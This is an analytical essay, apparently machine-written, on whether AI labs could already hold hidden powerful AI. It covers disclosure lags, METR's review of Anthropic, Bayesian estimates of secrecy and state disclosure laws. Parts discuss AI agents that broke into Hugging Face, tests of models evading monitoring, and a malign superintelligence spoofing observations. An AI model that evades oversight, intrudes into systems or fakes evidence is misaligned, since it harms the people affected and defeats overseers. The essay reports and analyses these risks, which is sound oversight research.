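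These short lags probably make the labs look more open than they are. Outsiders can measure a lag only after it ends, so the sample excludes any capability that a lab is still hiding, and these may have the longest lags. An AECI score also reveals little about a model. It doesn't show, for example, what the model can do in cybersecurity or how much of Anthropic's research it now does.

Outsiders know even less about OpenAI's internal model, because Pachocki published only its pretraining loss. That loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and 机器之心 reports examples from Kaplan of how large the gain can be. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but AECI scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. In a milder case from Anthropic's table, the August internal model had both a lower loss and a lower AECI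 score than Opus 5.5. OpenAI's internal model could therefore be much more than two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, or hardly ahead at all, depending on its later training.

Comparing losses also can't show which company is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The best internal figures are 0.732 for OpenAI and 0.225 for Anthropic, but the choice of units alone can make a large difference. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.732 per token is the same as 0.183 per character. The choice of text also matters, since repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel.

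AECI allows a better but still imperfect comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on it, three points below Fable 5.2, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Anthropic has no score for OpenAI's internal model.

None of these scales has a level that corresponds to "outperforms people in virtually every field". overfeed.news reports Pachocki's view that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and that further transformative capabilities should appear between about 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's internal model hasn't reached that range. But the prediction may be unreliable. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointing out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

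The importance of a four-month lead therefore depends on how far the public models are from the threshold. The lead hardly matters to someone who thinks they are ten years short of a powerful AI, but it matters a great deal to someone who thinks they are six months short, because the labs may already have covered most of that distance. If the threshold is merely "stronger than any public model", the figures are almost enough to show that Anthropic has passed it. They also suggest that OpenAI has, but that conclusion needs the support of the Axios report.

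### What METR could and could not see at Anthropic

All of these figures come from the companies. The closest thing to an independent check is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

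METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main evidence was AECI, which Bot Mutiny reports had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

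The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure understates Anthropic's progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica, it was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

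If the pace of progress has doubled, a four-month disclosure lag now covers as much progress as an eight-month lag did before, so a short lag is less reassuring than it would have been in 2024.

Readers of the assessment have to take a lot of this on trust because Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence. However, METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, to say whether its findings depended on them, and to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Fuller disclosure might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

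The assessment also revealed that Anthropic had been more confident in an earlier public statement than in the private version behind it. In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

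The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public learned this almost four months later, and only because Anthropic had given METR access. Of all the lags in 2026, this one best fits Kokotajlo's guess. It also most resembles the case he was worried about, since it concerns what a lab's models were doing inside the lab.

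Anthropic has since proposed to make such things easier to follow. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and have labs track three more things:

- how capable models are after all their training, on an index such as ECI;
- how well they can evade monitoring, in internal tests designed for the purpose;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work still has a person involved.

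The third would show outsiders what a lab is doing with its unreleased models, which no test score can do. It may also be the hardest to report honestly, judging by the two versions of the August document.

Another reason Kaplan doesn't rely on loss is that, if labs agreed to limit it as part of the effort to slow AI development, a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. It could, for instance, change the end of the training schedule or test on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers wouldn't notice, because they don't pay for a low loss. But to look weak on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. Outsiders can probably trust the loss figures of late 2026 more than figures published under such a limit.

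Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, including access to unreleased models. If they keep that promise, the next assessment may have fewer gaps.

### The labs that have disclosed less

Very little of this evidence is about labs other than OpenAI and Anthropic. The employees in the Axios report were talking about those two labs. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and the other leading labs to publish their losses. Anthropic did so four days later, but Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs do not appear to have published anything comparable about their internal models.

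One widely quoted lag does cover Chinese labs, but it measures something else. Open-weight models are models whose developers let anyone download and run them, and many of the best are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the most capable of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, in data that run to about May. That is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. (OpenAI released those two more than eight months apart, so the same gap can look quite different in points and in months.)

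This figure compares only released models. If the closed labs' internal models are about four months ahead of their public ones, the best open-weight model is about eight months behind the best model in existence. The figure also excludes any models the Chinese labs have not released. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it thoroughly, but the tests don't show how capable its unreleased successor is.

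Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, published on May 8, 2026, as unreleased, which suggests that the company sometimes announces systems the public cannot use. Its released models were also close to the best in the spring. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 on Epoch's index, compared with 158.2 for GPT-5.5 and 155.1 for Meta's Muse Spark, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The best guess for Google DeepMind and Meta can be the same as for Anthropic, a hidden lead of about four months, since it is reasonable to assume that labs with similar public models have similar internal ones. But the bell curve around that guess should be much wider, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish, and labs that choose to publish may not be typical. A lab might keep quiet because its internal model is embarrassingly weak or because it is alarmingly strong. As the earlier calculation showed,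 widening the curve raises the chance that a lab has passed any threshold above the best guess. The labs that have disclosed least may therefore account for a large share of the probability that someone already has a powerful AI.

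## How far silence about a project counts against its existence

No lab has announced a powerful AI, and nobody outside the labs has produced good evidence of one. The more likely the public would have been to hear about such an AI, the more this silence lowers the probability that one exists.

Let *p* be the probability that some project has built a powerful AI, and *d* the probability that, if so, the public would have noticed by now. Silence can come about in two ways. Either there is no project, which has probability 1 − *p*, or there is one that nobody has noticed, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *pd*, so:

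P(project exists, given silence) = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability *p* that a project exists, before accounting for silence, is 20%, so that 200 out of 1,000 possible worlds contain one. If the chance *d* that the public would know about a project is 50%, the public knows about it in 100 of those worlds. The other 100 are among the 900 worlds where the public knows of no project, so silence lowers the probability from 20% to 11.1%. If *d* is 10%, the probability falls only to 18.4%, and if *d* is 90%, it falls to 2.4%. Two people who agree on *p* can therefore reach answers that differ by a factor of more than seven if one puts *d* at 10% and the other at 90%.

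The estimate of *p* has to exclude the silence as evidence. Someone who gives a lab a 5% chance because "we would have heard otherwise" has already taken the silence into account, so putting that 5% into the formula would count it twice.

*d* also depends on how old the project is. Suppose secrets last four months on average and, while they last, are equally likely to come out on any day. A powerful AI would then have a 78% chance of still being secret after one month, 37% after four months, and 5% after a year. If the 20% is spread evenly over completion dates in the past year, *d* is 68% and silence lowers the probability to 7.3%. If it is spread evenly over only the past two months, *d* is 21% and silence lowers the probability only to 16.4%. The silence so far is therefore weak evidence for anyone who thinks powerful AI has only just become possible.

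The formula also assumes no false alarms, which is clearly wrong for AI. Suppose a believable rumour would appear with probability 50% if a project existed and 30% if it didn't. Silence then lowers the probability that the project exists from 20% to only 15.2%, and a rumour raises it to 29.4%. A lab with something to hide might welcome false rumours, because they would make a true one less convincing.

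### What could give a project away

Employees can reveal what a model does, and they can do it within days. But few of them may know. Kokotajlo, in his essay for the AI Futures Project, expects only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff to know about an AGI project's latest systems. He thinks such a project would need fewer people than Dragonfly and Maven, two secret Google projects that employees helped to expose in 2018. (Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, and Maven analysed drone footage for the US military.)

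People may also not believe an employee who speaks out, because after years of hype, "our AI is speeding up research enormously" sounds like marketing. Logs, internal papers or a large set of internal messages would be more convincing, but copying them is riskier than talking to a reporter. The employees who described "far more powerful" models to Axios in November gave no measurements, and outsiders couldn't roughly estimate how much more powerful those models were until the companies published some.

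Government involvement could make leaks less effective. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to tell the White House about it, partly to protect themselves. A president who already knows is likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor and can help discredit them.

Staff movements can give an earlier but vaguer warning. A burst of hiring, or several well-known researchers going quiet at once, might show that a lab is concentrating on something before it has built anything, but there are usually more ordinary explanations. A lab can also avoid suspicious departures by moving people to other teams, and a lab whose AI does most of the research has less need to hire.

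Customers test a released model more thoroughly than anyone else, but only after the disclosure lag, and they can't test a model that the lab never sells. They might still notice such a model indirectly, because a lab with far more computing power than its public products could need is probably using the rest internally. But outsiders can't calculate the excess without knowing how much computing power each product uses, and labs rarely publish that.

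Investors sometimes get information that customers don't. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its progress. Companies have legal reasons to be careful about what they leave out of such filings, but a state project has no shareholders, so those reasons don't apply to it.

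Foreign intelligence services may learn of a project early, through hacking or informants, but they have little reason to tell the public. Kokotajlo thinks the Chinese government would probably find out about an American AGI project whether or not Americans did. An agency that has found nothing should therefore have stronger evidence against a project than a member of the public who has heard nothing. If *p* is 20%, an agency that had an 80% chance of finding such a project but found none should lower its estimate to 4.8%. A member of the public with a *d* of 20% should lower theirs only to 16.7%.

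Chip sales show how much computing power exists and, roughly, who owns it, and the figures arrive fairly quickly. On November 4, 2026, five weeks after the third quarter ended, Epoch AI published an estimate that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, had doubled from the second quarter to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But a sold chip may not be running yet. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold and 16 million were in operation, assuming that installation takes three months. The 4 million not yet running are at least as many as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably had altogether, so an error of a few weeks in the assumed delay would change the estimate of running chips by enough to equip a serious lab.

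Power use and satellite images can reveal a large data centre during construction, months before anyone trains a model there. Outsiders can also estimate the size of foreign sites. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. But from above, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one used for secret research. A lab could also start a secret project in a data centre that outsiders already know about.

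A lack of physical evidence counts mainly against projects that nobody has heard of. It makes a large unknown lab in the desert less likely, because somebody would probably have seen the building. It hardly affects the probability that Google or Anthropic has a hidden model, since everyone knows they have the chips.

If a project could be noticed in five ways, each with an independent 30% chance of exposing it, *d* is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%. But a lab that takes secrecy seriously will probably guard against all five. Suppose half of projects are careless, with a 55% chance of exposure through each route, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average for each route is still 30%, but *d* drops to 60.4%. If *p* is 20%, silence then lowers the probability that a project exists to 9.0%, rather than the 4.0% implied by the first calculation. Nearly all of that 9.0% comes from careful projects,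 so any project that has stayed hidden is probably unusually hard to find.

### Whether a lab could automate its research in secret

Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would try to keep it secret while using the system to automate their research and build much more powerful systems. If they succeeded, *d* would be low when it mattered most. They would have strong reasons to try, including fear of nationalisation, but it is less clear that they could succeed.

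The main argument that a lab could keep a powerful AI secret is that AI would replace the people who might talk. A few scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, and the lab could read all of those workers' messages, question them at any time and erase their memories afterwards. A government would have to lock up human researchers to control them this tightly. The lab could also use AI to monitor its remaining employees' computers for signs of whistleblowing, and to give each employee only the information they need for a particular task.

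The argument depends on the lab being able to control its AI workers, and events in 2026 cast doubt on that. For example, the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face left evidence on that company's computers. A lab would struggle to keep its agents secret if they sometimes broke into other companies.

The cost of developing a powerful AI also makes it harder to keep secret. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Investors who fund such spending like to see a growing number of customers, and it is hard to win customers with a secret product. However, a lab could keep selling weaker models to the public while using its best one internally, which would require almost no change from what labs do now. It could also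 sell limited access to a few firms that would pay a great deal for it, such as trading firms, or get the money from a government.

Competition makes it harder for a lab to keep a powerful model secret. A lab that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a rival that releases a slightly worse one. If the rival is only a few months behind, its next release will also show what has become possible. Secrecy is therefore easier for a lab with a long lead, or for several labs that all hold back at once.

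Secrecy would also be harder if training required contact with customers, but Kokotajlo expects secrecy to be feasible if AGI comes within a few years. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because it depends on training methods that the labs don't publish.

The size of the data centres is a weaker objection to a secret project, because companies would build most of them before the secret work began. And if automated research took only a few months to produce much more powerful systems, the project could be over before it showed up in chip statistics or quarterly reports.

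A commercial lab could probably hide a powerful AI for a few months but would struggle to do so for much more than a year. The labs of 2026 seem bad at keeping secrets: dozens of employees have talked to a reporter, and two companies have published figures for their best internal models. But these labs are not trying very hard to hide their progress. For a system a few months old, a *d* of around one half seems reasonable for a company, and a lower figure for a state project. These are judgements that no existing data set could confirm.

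### What computing power reveals about capability

Estimates based on chips and electricity are useful only if outsiders can infer capability from computing power. Anthropic's disclosure of December 4 suggests that they have been doing this badly. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. 机器之心 reports a similar statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who added that many of the models had used far fewer than 10²⁶. According to backslashN, the company clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning, so the gap isn't explained by the figure leaving out that later stage of training.

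Vladimir Nesov, who makes unusually detailed estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using the computing power of about 50,000 H100s. In a reply to backslashN, he said 25,000 H100s was more likely. To make the new figure fit what he believed about Anthropic's prices, he also had to change his guesses about the size of the models, the number format used in training and how efficiently the chips ran. An outsider can get a plausible total from several wrong assumptions, and often can't check them individually.

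Anthropic had corrected this sort of mistake before. In a note that Willison (2025) quoted in March 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had contacted him after he published a piece about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Even without any mistakes, the calculation gives a wide range. Epoch AI converts training operations into cost with this formula:

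cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

In estimates for some Chinese labs, Epoch assumes that a chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a utilisation (the fraction of that speed achieved in practice) between 0.15 and 0.35 in pretraining. If an outsider knew that a lab ran 50,000 such chips for 100 days on one model, they could only estimate the total as between 0.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. They couldn't tell whether the model passed 10²⁶, the threshold used in American state laws.

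A lab's spending is also a poor guide to whether it has trained a particular model. By the same formula, training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes between 80 million and 187 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs roughly $240 million to $560 million, or between 2% and 6% of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. Anthropic could therefore train an extra model of this size without any visible change in its spending.

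Human research can improve a model without showing up in chip sales, though outsiders tend to assume that big improvements come from more computing. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that larger or better pretraining explained the model's sudden improvement. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive, and gave more of them to external reviewers. Both explanations may be partly right.

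Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that algorithms have improved so quickly that training computation is no longer a sufficient guide to capability. This lowers *d*, because not finding a gigantic secret cluster is then weaker evidence against a secret project.

### Why a lab may notice late

An employee can reveal only what somebody at the lab knows, and a lab has to test an AI to find out what it can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this testing mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and assume that a test may detect less than the AI can do, but never more. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it is a lower bound and is usually below the AI's true level.

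How far short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, *r*, which can differ from one part of the scale to another. If the AI has reached level *y*, the chance that the tests have shown it to be past a threshold *y*\* is:

P(detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y

If *r* is 1 throughout, the chance of detection is zero when the AI crosses the threshold, 39% when it is half a unit past, 63% at one unit and 86% at two. If nobody has written tests for some part of the scale, *r* is zero there, and the AI can move through that part without changing the estimate. Bova and colleagues attribute such gaps to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between labs, which can leave testers short of resources or stop people from acting on what they find.

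Small testing budgets can also make it harder to tell how capable an AI is. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated tests of AI systems from 2025 to 2030, using data on the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The threshold was a 50% success rate on tasks of about two weeks. In the data, doubling the length of a task roughly doubled the cost of running it, so the longest tasks use up most of the budget. The simulation assumed that testers who are short of money drop the hardest tasks first, so halving the budget roughly halves the length of the longest task they run. The dropped tasks are the ones that would best show whether the AI had crossed the threshold.

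Bova compared two ways of using the results. The first, which is close to normal practice, scores the AI on the tasks it solves, with more weight on harder ones. With a reduced budget, this method detected the crossing late and, in a growing share of runs, missed it entirely. The second fits a curve to success rates at different task lengths and uses it to estimate the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. This method worked well even after large budget cuts. But the simulation generated its results from curves of the same type, with a fixed slope, which gave the second method an advantage it may not have with real models.

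Strong models are already reaching the limits of existing tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A result like that can't show whether a model is slightly or far above the limit.

Some thresholds are harder still to detect because they concern a rate of change. Cotra explains that for Anthropic to count its progress as dramatically accelerated, overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing or some other input. A lab needs several months of results to see that the trend is steeper, and then has to work out why.

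Cotra concluded in November, from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed this threshold, although Anthropic said in its filing only that it might do so imminently. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic's own researchers found much of the evidence hard to interpret, so the disagreement need not mean that the company was hiding anything. It does suggest that a powerful AI could exist for some time without anyone at the lab being certain enough to report it.

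### What labs must disclose about unreleased models

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter complaining that AI companies have "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks. California and New York have since passed laws that cover unreleased models, but most of the information companies must share goes to officials.

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models,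 including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

A lab can publish its framework without revealing what its newest model can do, because the framework describes procedures. The report on a particular model is due only when the lab deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving it to outside testers doesn't count. A lab could therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

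State officials should hear more than the public does. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report that anonymises and combines the details of these incidents.

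Legislators considered requiring more public disclosure. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a hearing on September 11, 2025, they had removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes.

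SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't protect them for telling a newspaper, and the public can't request the reports. SB 53 also doesn't cover an engineer who only uses the model, though older California law protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the authorities.

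Kaplan's disclosure reveals a larger gap in the law's reporting requirements. If most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, most are not frontier models under the law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above that threshold, but the reports and quarterly summaries cover only its frontier models. It could legally leave out an internal model below the threshold, however capable. The whistleblower section has no such limit, because it refers to foundation models, which are not defined by computing power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

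New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day and is very similar. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* gives the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, so the law has the same gap. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that frameworks must cover internal use and the security of unreleased models, while the public report is again due at deployment. Developers must send summaries of internal risk assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They have 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter deadline than California's, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version has no outside audits or whistleblower protections.

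Illinois went further with SB 315, which will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor with access to a lab may find things the lab would have left out of a summary. How much this raises *d* will depend on what auditors are allowed to examine and how much of it they are allowed to publish.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This probably covers many models below the American threshold. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the Act requires disclosure to regulators, whereas California requires publication. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, so a model used only for a lab's own research may be exempt.

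These laws therefore raise *d* for some officials more than for the public. An official in Sacramento who has read several quarterly summaries and found nothing alarming has better evidence than a newspaper reader, but can't share it. For the public, the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk still makes a lab's explicit denial somewhat more credible, though a lab can stay silent without violating it.

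### What inspectors would add

Evaluators working inside a lab could find what satellites and chip statistics miss. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to check safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as how the company divides its computing power between uses. That breakdown could reveal a large internal project in a publicly known data centre.

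METR had to leave out most of its best evidence when it reported on Anthropic, but it could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A conclusion may be enough for estimating *d*. An evaluator can state that a lab has no model above a given threshold without explaining how any of its models work. The statement is stronger evidence if the evaluator can choose when to make it and outsiders know that the lab can't block the release of a bad result. Evaluators would still miss things, since a lab might not show them everything and they depend on the same imperfect tests.

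Suppose five independent labs each have a 5% chance of having a powerful AI, and *d* is 30% for each. Given silence about all five, the chance that at least one has it is 16.5%. If evaluators raise *d* to 90% at only the two most cooperative labs, that chance falls to 11.2%, nearly all of it from the other three. If they raise *d* to 90% at all five, it falls to 2.6%.

Kokotajlo proposes much greater openness. Once a lab's models reached certain scores, it would publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally, and let employees criticise its safety arguments in public without approval. This would bring *d* close to one for any lab that kept its promises. He accepts that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, but thinks the most capable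 foreign governments would know most of them anyway.

International agreements need a different kind of check, because a country might hide a lab that no evaluator knows about. Most proposals rely on monitoring large groups of chips. One that backslashN describes, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods on the grounds that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Such monitoring would raise *d* only for unknown projects above some minimum size, and better methods keep reducing the size that a dangerous project needs.

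How quickly this happens is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. Nesov suggests that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the methods of 2026. If he is right, inspectors who could reliably detect any training run above 10²⁵ operations (about 2,900 H100s running for 100 days) would have a tenfold margin today. That margin would last about 15 months if efficiency improved sixfold each year and a secret project had access to the best methods.

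## Why conditioning on a slowdown leaves a minimum probability

Even if nobody can rule out a hidden AI in the real world, it might be possible to describe an imaginary world where one is very unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to do this by giving their predictive model news of events that would slow AI development before prompting it for research.

Their suggestions include a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a diplomatic breakdown that damages supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing, a collapse in AI funding and a catastrophic solar flare. An operator might write several newspaper reports of an earthquake in 2028, add the title of an alignment paper from 2040, and have the model continue the text. The event can be undesirable, as long as the model assigns it a reasonably high probability and it would slow AI down a lot. The most extreme suggestion is an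 all-out nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to continue their work for a long time without anybody building an AI.

In *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, Jermyn (2022) had earlier suggested something much milder, a US ban on exporting AI chip designs. American companies design most of these chips but make them abroad, so the ban would set production back a few years while the industry built factories in the US. Jermyn thought a predictive model would rate such a ban as quite plausible, given the country's history of protectionism.

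### What a disaster can remove

If a powerful AI exists by the date of the requested text, either it exists already or somebody builds it in the meantime. Let *e* be the probability that one exists now, and *l* the probability that somebody builds one by that date if none exists now. Then:

P(a powerful AI by that date) = e + (1 − e) × l

With *e* at 5% and *l* at 40%, the total is 43%. A disaster that cuts *l* to 1% lowers the total to about 6%. A worse disaster could bring the total closer to 5% but never below it, because an earthquake in 2028 can't change what a lab had built in 2026.

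If *e* is 20%, the total starts at 52% and the same disaster lowers it only to about 21%. This is why uncertainty about other labs matters to the plan. Someone considering a single lab might put *e* at 5%, but with five labs that each have a 5% chance, *e* is 22.6% if the labs are independent and 16.8% if they depend on a shared technique. The minimum rises to whichever figure is right, and no news about future chip production will lower it.

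The formula includes any powerful AI that has existed by the date of the text, but the operators care whether one still exists to write it. A real nuclear war might destroy the data centre that houses a hidden AI. If *e* is 20% and half of all hidden AIs would be lost this way, the probability that one still exists afterwards drops to about 11%. Hubinger and colleagues don't rely on this reduction because they assume that a hidden AI could have faked the reports of the war.

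### How much a chip disaster would slow AI

The figure of 1% for *l* may also be too optimistic. The best case for it comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They study the length of software task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, it depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power too. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, it follows that:

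growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research computing

Here *c* is a constant, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues project that AI will reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. A disaster that stopped the growth of computing power would eventually nearly stop progress.

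Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens slightly for the largest models.

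More importantly, they assume that computing power is the only thing limiting research on algorithms. This rules out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development through better software alone. Recent statements from Anthropic make that possibility harder to dismiss. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes Sam McCandlish's view that much of the recent improvement in AI came from better algorithms.

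An earthquake that destroyed every chip factory would still leave the roughly 20 million AI chips already made. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Under this equation, a lab that can't buy new chips but keeps its old ones doesn't slow down at first. If it loses 90% of its research chips, it still progresses at 35% of its former pace.

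That 35% assumes the lab keeps all its researchers. If most of them are AIs, they need chips too, and losing 90% of both inputs would cut the pace to 10%. Tadepalli also argues that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, not the 80% METR estimated, because the company probably increased its research computing at the same time. If so, losing chips would slow research more than METR's figure suggests.

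Smaller training runs might also make some existing algorithms less useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A lab that had to return to smaller runs would lose part of that gain. But Davidson doubts that this dependence on scale would do much to stop AI progress from accelerating through software alone.

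Destroying the factories might therefore cut *l* from 40% to about 15%, not 1%. The total would then be 19% if *e* is 5%, and 32% if *e* is 20%. Cutting *l* to 1% would probably require destroying the data centres too, or a ban that governments enforce for decades. Both are less likely than an earthquake.

### Why unlikely news makes a hidden AI more likely

The calculations so far kept *e* the same after the news of the disaster, which is correct only if the news is equally likely with and without a hidden AI. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a malign superintelligence would make the news much more likely, because the AI could spoof, which here means produce false observations that look like those of a world without it.

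Let *m* be the prior probability that a malign AI already exists, *s* the probability that it would produce the observation the operators ask for, and *q* the probability of that observation if there is no such AI. By Bayes' rule:

P(malign AI exists, given the observation) = ms ÷ (ms + (1 − m)q)

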